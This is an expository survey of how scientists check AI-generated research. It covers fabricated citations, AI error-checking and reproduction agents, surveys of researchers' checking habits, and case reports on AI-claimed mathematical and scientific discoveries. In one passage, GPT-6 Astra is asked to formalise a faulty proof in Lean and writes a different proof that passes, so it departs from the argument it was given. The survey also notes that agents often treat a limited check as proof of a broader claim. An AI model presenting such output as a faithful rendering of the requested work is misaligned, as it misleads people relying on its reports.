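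Corrections after publication are rare. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, adds that among the other 1.6%, no paper was retracted for its fabricated references and no correction addressed them. The affected papers include 28 reports of clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

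Researchers disagree about when publishers should retract papers with fabricated references. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, call for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for all of its content. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. One paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic" because it didn't distinguish references that matter to a paper's findings from incidental ones. The audit's count therefore doesn't show how many papers have wrong conclusions.

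### Checking a research agent statement by statement

Experts have to check individual statements to find out whether conclusions are right. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report such an audit of Kosmos, an AI agent that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes a report that links its statements to code or papers. Scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate.

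| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

At the overall rate, a report with 34 statements would contain about seven inaccurate ones. The difference between categories matters more to a reader, because the interpretations are usually the new scientific claims and are also the hardest to check.

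The percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Statements from the same report may also share an error. The developers published the audit in their own paper, and three reports can't represent everything that users ask the system to do. The 2026 test by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, in which the original researchers rejected both AI-written papers, was independent of the agents' developers. But the researchers judged whole papers, so the test gives no comparable rate for individual statements.

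### AI that looks for errors in published papers

Checking every statement by hand is too slow for thousands of papers, so some auditors use AI to find possible errors and have people check a sample. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 2,500 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR.

GPT-5 first listed objective errors, such as invalid derivations, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. In a second request, GPT-5 removed likely false alarms. The system flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers. The average number of errors flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

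Bianchi and colleagues themselves checked 316 flagged errors in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some false alarms came from the software that converted the papers to text. In one paper, it dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 flagged the resulting formula as wrong. Another false alarm came from a different paper, where GPT-5 misread a definition that used the letter $Z$ for a quantity that usually has a different symbol.

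To measure how many errors the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60%. If both rates held everywhere, the true number of errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025 would be

$$5.9 \times \frac{0.832}{0.60} \approx 8.2,$$

compared with 5.3 in 2021. But the 60 papers weren't typical, because each had at least one flagged error that the system considered potentially substantive, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

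Reading the upward trend as a real increase in errors also assumes that the checker worked equally well on papers from every year. False alarms alone probably don't explain the increase, because the checker's precision would have had to fall from 100% to about 64%. Longer appendices could have contributed, but the number of errors found still rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages. They didn't measure whether the checker's ability to find errors changed with the age of the papers.

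Most of the errors were minor. The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 substantive and the AI considered 76, but they agreed on only 62 of these. The serious errors included an invalid step in a paper on optimal control, which undermined three of its four main theoretical results. In another paper, a reviewer confirmed the AI's objection by constructing a counterexample to the theorem, which is stronger evidence than agreement between two readers.

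The study doesn't show that AI caused the increase. ICLR papers already averaged 4.1 flagged errors in 2018, long before ChatGPT was released. These figures are also a useful baseline for judging AI-written papers.

The system also suggested corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed errors. It got 157 right, which is 75.8% of its suggestions but only 65% of the errors. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50, so it makes sense to use the tool to decide where a person should look first.

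A mismatch between an AI and the published record can also expose an error in the record. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios at first trusted a standard reference database when his model's predicted boiling points disagreed with it. The disagreement alone couldn't show which to believe, but he then checked the original papers and found that the database was wrong.

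### Attempts to reproduce claims with AI agents

A paper with no visible mistakes can still report a result that nobody else can reproduce. Researchers at SAI Labs used AI agents to test 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its materials, reran experiments where possible and compared the results.

According to Qazinform, 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Qazinform doesn't report the precision of the agents' verdicts or mention any human check of them. A failed attempt may mean that the claim is false, but the agent may also have lacked the data or computing power, or made a mistake. The results therefore measure how much of this research current agents could reproduce rather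 than how much of it is true.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a much larger campaign, in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 of the conference's papers. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%. The campaign also showed that a single attempt can be unreliable. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so at least one attempt on each must have been faulty or have tested something different.

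The rules of Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) may have favoured positive results, because verified claims would appear on a leaderboard. Hugging Face offered early entrants $20 of computing credit, too little to repeat large experiments at full scale. An AI judge assessed the records, so the percentages measure what that judge accepted.

### A checker for authors before submission

Authors can judge criticism of their own paper well because they know what they did and can often test the objection. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google offered authors its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), the AI checker that did well on the SPOT benchmark of known errors. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers. Only the authors saw the feedback.

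In a survey afterwards, 35.4% of respondents whose papers included theory said that PAT had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said that it had prompted them to run new experiments. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, only 11.6% of respondents reported significant gaps.

The two published accounts of the ICML survey don't fully agree. The conference's retrospective reports 869 responses, with 73.3% of respondents finding the feedback very or mostly helpful. The research paper on PAT by Jayaram and colleagues reports 733 responses and puts that share at 90.7%. The paper also describes the 35.4% as a share of all respondents' papers, while the retrospective limits it to papers with theory.

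An hour spent on a repair suggests that the author took the problem seriously, but nobody else confirmed that the gap was real or that the repair worked. The survey also doesn't report what share of PAT's comments were correct, although one common complaint was that PAT marked valid proofs as wrong. Even if each response concerned a different paper, the survey covered fewer than one in five of the papers reviewed, and authors whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to reply.

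Google's developers wrote both accounts, and the conference's organisers co-wrote the retrospective. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered PAT to their own authors. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the same gaps authors would have found with an ordinary chatbot or by rereading their papers before the deadline.

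## Surveys and reader studies: how scientists check AI output

Large surveys of researchers mostly ask whether they use AI, not how they check its output. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, cite a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two German organisations, of whom 43.2% used AI to write code. Their own study is much smaller but asks directly about checking.

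### What scientists report doing

O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 survey responses from July and August 2025. Respondents described one recent research task for which they had used an AI tool, then answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" Nearly all the respondents worked in the United States, 41% were student research assistants, and 62% mainly used ChatGPT.

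| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a benchmark | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |
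| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked another AI | 0.4% |

The most common checks are routine and show that the code runs and that its output looks reasonable to the person who asked for it. A comparison with a known answer is stronger because it can expose errors in both the model's output and the user's expectations. One respondent ran AI-written code on a small dataset whose regression result was already known, and another made two short data files with answers that were easy to work out. Benchmarks, test suites, colleagues' reviews and hand calculations together appeared in at most 68 accounts (13%). Even a test suite is an independent check only if the expected answers come from somewhere other than the model.

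How much a routine check establishes depends on the task. Looking at a plot is enough to confirm that its bars have changed colour, but not that the code kept all the data. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check mentioned. Running the code shows that the error message has gone, but the repair may have changed the analysis. Only 7 of the 59 respondents who used AI for mathematical or scientific computing relied on running the code alone.

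Respondents may have left out checks they did, or claimed more care than they took. In the same sample, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of code against expected results, but only 2.8% mentioned a test suite when describing how they judged the AI's output. Either many of them forgot to mention their tests, or they don't usually write tests for this kind of task.

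For literature reviews, the basic check is to open the cited paper. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), researchers described confirming by hand that the papers a model suggested were relevant, then checking again after the model drafted or revised the text. They kept no lasting record of what they had verified, so a co-author couldn't tell which statements still needed checking.

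Researchers who avoid AI can still pass on its errors. In a Physics World opinion piece, *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, Sharp admits that she has copied references from other papers without checking them. She warns that this habit could now put a hallucinated reference into a paper written entirely by people. arXiv has announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions clearly show that they did not check a model's output.

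### Errors that scientists missed

Records of actual use can reveal mistakes that a survey would miss. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at a US university and examined chat logs from ten of them. Eleven of the 14 said they ran generated code and inspected the result. Four used the model's own explanation as a check, including one who accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Most of the researchers were confident they could catch errors.

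The logs contained three cases in which they hadn't:

- One researcher asked for code that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The code smoothed the signal over a window twice as long as it should have been and never merged duplicate events, although a comment said that it did. The researcher noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.
- Another asked ChatGPT which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. It recommended one for its coding style and error handling, but the two checks gave participants different instructions and numbers of attempts.
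- A third asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a program that controlled cameras. The new version left out the code that turned them on, and the researcher discovered the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight.

Inspecting the output works best for catching errors that make it look wrong. Missing recordings are easy to notice, but a signal smoothed over the wrong window can still look plausible.

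Fourteen interviews can't establish how often scientists miss errors. O'Brien cites an experiment in which programmers overlooked incorrect information in 39% of the ChatGPT answers they reviewed. The models in both studies are old, and newer agents can run and test their own code. Scientists who use these agents may spend more time judging whether the agents' tests were adequate. This matters because agents often accept a limited check as proof of a broader claim.

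### Whether confidence reflects checking

Respondents in the 2025 survey rated their confidence in judging the AI's output at about 4 out of 5. These ratings barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (0.05), and correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in doing the task without it (0.30). This may mean that trust in the tool partly replaces checking, but respondents' short written accounts are also a crude measure of what they did. Either way, a scientist's assurance that an output is fine is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone has checked it.

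*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with perceived productivity in its full sample of 868 scientists. The strongest predictor of how productive scientists felt was the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once, although this explained only about 10% of the variation. Scientists who used testing, code review and version control less also tended to feel more productive. One possible reason is that testing takes time and reveals mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. The survey didn't measure code quality, so it can't show who was actually more productive.

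### Recognising generated abstracts

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) gave reviewers a mix of real medical abstracts and ones that ChatGPT had written from a title and a journal name. The generated abstracts reported results from studies that never took place. Reviewers mistook 32% of the generated abstracts for real ones and 14% of the real abstracts for generated ones. They were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to accept a real abstract as a generated one ($0.86/0.32$), which makes their acceptance fairly weak evidence that a study existed.

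The reviewers knew that some abstracts were generated, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, so its error rates may not apply to current models. Recognising AI writing is also a different skill from finding errors, because a scientist may use AI to describe a real experiment accurately.

### How readers judge a model's answers

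Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They measured the model's internal confidence, using token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and a true-or-false self-check for trivia. They then asked the model to explain its answers and showed the explanations to 301 native English speakers in the United States, recruited online, who estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

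Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence and less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers more reliably.

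The size of the overestimation depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader used to better performance would naturally expect too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, which came from changing the explanations. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves and had to rely on the wording. A chemist may rely on wording less when reading about chemistry, but could rely on it about as much as the participants did when reading about statistics.

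### Whether an explanation exposes an error

A good explanation should make a wrong answer easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability. To measure it, they sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without an explanation. They then calculate the share of correct judgements in each group when raters see the explanation, and take the average:

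$$v_{\mathrm{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\mathrm{FP}} + v_{\mathrm{TN}} + v_{\mathrm{FN}} + v_{\mathrm{TP}}\right).$$

FP are wrong answers that the rater at first accepted, TN are wrong answers the rater at first rejected, FN are right answers the rater at first rejected, and TP are right answers the rater at first accepted. A reader who accepts everything scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, that reader still averages 0.5, but has an ordinary accuracy of 90%.

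Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With 152 judgements of each kind, the difference is only four judgements and could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no sign that the explanations helped these students.

Most of the study used language models as raters. Their agreement with the students was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. According to these raters, more accurate models tended to give explanations that were worse at exposing errors. But strong models probably make their mistakes on harder problems, where errors are difficult to spot with any explanation. They also make fewer mistakes. A model that is right on 95% of 200 questions gives only ten wrong answers, and those ten carry half the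 weight in the score.

Zhu and colleagues then tested hedging. They ranked a model's answers by its confidence, rewrote the explanations of the least confident ones to sound uncertain, and varied how many they rewrote. If the least confident answers had been the wrong ones, hedging only some of the explanations should have worked best. Instead, hedging all or none was usually best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. They conclude that models often fail to identify their own errors.

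The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the benefit that Steyvers and colleagues found. If a hedge lowers a reader's estimate that an answer is right from 90% to 60%, the reader's calibration may improve, but they will still say "right" if they have to choose between "right" and "wrong". Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions on which the model's confidence varied widely, so the wording could convey more information. Hedging may therefore help readers set their expectations without helping them find particular errors.

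Adding information from outside the explanation worked better. For mathematics, comparing the answer with several others and pointing out disagreements raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and flag doubtful ones raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. The stronger model can also make mistakes, so its flags don't replace looking up the source.

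### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking AI output can take as long as doing the work without AI. Anthropic interviewed 125 scientists (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025), and concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews. A mathematician said that verifying the output used up the time saved, and a security researcher said that having to confirm every detail defeated the purpose of using an agent. Yet 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research.

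An AI conducted these interviews and helped identify their themes. The participants came from crowdworking platforms, and the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. The interviews also didn't measure time spent checking.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) claims that researchers can distinguish a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work. This is too pessimistic for many tasks. For example, testing a program on a small dataset with a known answer takes less time than rewriting it. The paper itself proposes having a program check the reasoning so that people need to review only the assumptions and conclusions.

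If a check finds a share $d$ of errors, a share $e$ of outputs contain one, and each missed error costs $L$ hours to put right, a check that takes $c$ hours saves time on average only if

$$e\,d\,L > c.$$

A more accurate model can lead to more errors in finished work if scientists stop checking its output. Suppose a half-hour check finds 80% of errors and each missed error wastes ten hours. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 48 minutes, which is more than it takes. If a better model is wrong only 3% of the time, the check saves about 14 minutes, so a scientist concerned only with time would stop checking. Then 3% of the final results would be wrong, compared with 2% when the scientist checked the worse model's output.

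The calculation also leaves out the effect on other people. A half-hour check may not be worth the author's time, but it may save much more time for those who build on the result.

There is some evidence that people check AI output less when checking takes more effort. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check. One of their own respondents admitted to reading less of the code as it became more complicated, and mostly just running it to see what happened. This is riskiest with long programs, because there are more places where an error could go unnoticed.

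### Relying on tools that nobody can fully check

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because a model predicts or explains it well. They may also believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test. Or they may treat a tool as objective when it reflects the choices and data of the people who built it. If many laboratories use the same tools, fewer people will be able to notice what those tools miss.

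Some evidence from programming supports part of this concern. The survey paper by O'Brien, Parker and colleagues cites a randomised experiment by Anthropic researchers in which using an AI assistant impaired programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. It also cites observations of novices who greatly overestimated how well they understood generated code. Neither study tested whether using AI makes scientists misunderstand their own subject.

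A common reply is that scientists have always relied on instruments and colleagues they can't fully check. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much scientific knowledge depends on trust, and gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing how to design its lenses. Requiring every user to understand every step would rule out much modern science as well as AI.

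The reply shows that incomplete understanding is acceptable, but not that every tool deserves the same trust. Scientists test instruments against known standards and learn from experience which colleagues are reliable on which subjects. An engineering professor told O'Brien that people who work together for a long time learn each other's strengths and limits, but that the professor had not developed this sense for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, because its performance varied so much. A laboratory could build up a record of a model's reliability by testing each new version on tasks with known answers, as it would recalibrate an instrument after a repair.

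## Case reports: claimed discoveries and how they were checked

A claimed discovery may be false, or true but already known. A proof checker or a new measurement can show whether a result is true, but only a search of earlier work can show whether it is new. In most of the cases below, an AI company or research group announced a discovery and outsiders then examined it.

### What a proof assistant checks

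Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that breaks them. The kernel checks the finished proof in the same way whether a person or an AI model found it, and whatever method they used. A proof is no less trustworthy if a model failed thousands of times before finding it.

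A Lean proof can look finished when it is incomplete. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and an author can add an axiom that assumes part of what needs proving. Readers can search the code for both.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the prose claims. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, people still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem. They also have to check its definitions. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$, and a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, and they are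 much harder to notice in a statement that depends on dozens of definitions.

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, although $p(0) = 1$. GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted its proof even though the written proof was wrong.

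This can happen whenever the only test of a translation is whether Lean accepts it. The model revises its code until it passes, and if the written argument contains a mistake, the code has to depart from that argument to pass.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in general, than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. By their argument, no automatic translator can always be faithful, but people can still check a particular translation.

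### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and produced a 166-page manuscript. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version, according to the announcement, as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

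The Lean code compiled, and NPR found that few mathematicians believed the proof was wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute has said that the problem appears to be solved but that evaluating the solution will take time, according to Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of BBC reporting.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the manuscript and found that they differ. One example is a lemma about functions of two variables that repeat in both directions. It concerns an operator $N$, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse $N^{-1}$. The lemma limits the size of $N^{-1}F$ and its first $m$ derivatives, using the size of $F$ and its derivatives:

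$$\text{Manuscript: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The manuscript needs four extra derivatives of $F$, and the Lean code needs five. Both proofs break $F$ into waves and must show that the waves' contributions have a finite sum. In the manuscript, the contribution of a wave with frequency $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $(1+|k|)^{-3}$, which is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead of a third, which requires another derivative. It does not use the manuscript's stronger bound, so it does not verify that bound.

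In the second example, which comes from an argument that two solutions must be identical, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find the discrepancies and checked both examples by hand. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

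The Lean code is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, but much weaker evidence for the manuscript's intermediate results, which other mathematicians may want to reuse. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, also told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the manuscript.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem for almost a year, and they kept their drafts in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. OpenAI says it began its own attempt after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster believes the company knew more about their approach than it disclosed. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

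### Checking a statement without understanding its proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

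The physicists checked whether the formal statement matched the intended claim, which Lean cannot do. This was difficult because the statement has to define what it means for such a theory to exist. OpenAI convened the committee, but the Lean code is public, so others can repeat the check.

The Riemann hypothesis is easier to compare with its formal version because it is much shorter. It says that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the Riemann zeta function is a complex number with a real part of one half. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and Lean code that he said proved the hypothesis. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude and admitted that he did not yet fully understand the code.

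Accounts differ on how far others have checked the proof. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the actual problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper that day on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force on the fluid. Both articles report that nobody outside the team had checked it. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not released, so outsiders could not yet fully check it.

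### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

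The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair proofs. It isn't clear who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

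The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, or 2.4% if revisions are included. Neither figure is an error rate, because both cover only problems found within about a day and the three withdrawals came from a single mistake. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

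He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Readers who see only the convincing results can't tell how many of those without a Lean proof are likely to be wrong, because that depends partly on how many problems the model failed to solve. Suppose that a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 2% of the other 3,700. That makes 74 false proofs, so about one in five of the 374 convincing results would be wrong. If the model had solved the same 300 out of only 400 problems, the same 2% would give two false proofs.

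Reading the manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 and found only seven that seemed relevant and one that had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its output described one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because AI reviewers often flag sound work as wrong.

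News reports also disagree about whether the advisory group that OpenAI consulted backed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the group confirmed them, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it had not endorsed them.

OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland told reporters that people should treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. A Lean proof can't verify it, because the proof shows that a theorem is true but not how much help the model had in finding it.

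### Erdős problems: true but not new

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

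Checking the proofs would not have exposed this mistake, since the published solutions could all be correct. The episode is good evidence that GPT-5 could find relevant papers in a scattered literature, but no evidence that it could solve the problems itself.

Later models have produced more original work, though the degree of novelty varies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that AI generated a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI initially said that the ten problems in its August announcement had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

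An earlier paper can show that a result isn't new, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the result is new, because earlier work may use different terms or solve a more general problem.

### Predicted crystals and an automated laboratory

Google DeepMind's model GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 2.2 million new structures and considered about 380,000 of them the most stable. They tested stability by calculating whether each crystal had lower energy than competing combinations of the same elements. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

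These successes show that some of the predictions describe real materials, but they don't give a success rate for the rest because the 736 were not a random sample. A stability calculation also doesn't show whether a laboratory can make the crystal or whether it would be useful. According to TRT Haber, critics have objected that human scientists did not examine the predictions closely enough.

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

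In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In these versions, two elements that have separate positions in the predicted crystal share the same positions at random. Ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, although the ordered crystal often adds some weak peaks. Software that looks for the best match to the predicted crystal can therefore mistake the disordered version for it.

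Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could have analysed the patterns better and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Leeman and colleagues questioned which compounds the robots had made, and hence whether they were new, but did not dispute that the robots could make compounds without people. Careful measurements of the disputed samples could settle what A-Lab made, but showing that the compounds were new would still require comparing them with known disordered compounds as well as ordered ones.

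### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

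The Copenhagen group's statement raises doubt about how much Claude contributed. If the model had access to the group's findings, its correct answer is weaker evidence that it could have made the discovery without them. The statement does not cast doubt on whether the enzymes exist or work as described, which biochemists can test in a laboratory. Earlier work by another group could even make the result more credible.

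Settling this would require records showing what the group shared, when, and whether that material could have reached the model that worked on the enzymes. The Navier–Stokes dispute raises the same problem, because the company that made the claim holds most of the relevant records.

### A reference table that was wrong

When boiling points from Sebastian Pios's model differed from those in a reference database that dates back more than 75 years, the original papers showed that the database was wrong. Qazinform reports that his model also exposed a typing error in an older paper and inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had copied from century-old studies.

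Comparing a database value with the original paper can show that someone copied it incorrectly. But if the original measurement was wrong, the paper will contain the same wrong number, and only another measurement or independent evidence can expose the error.

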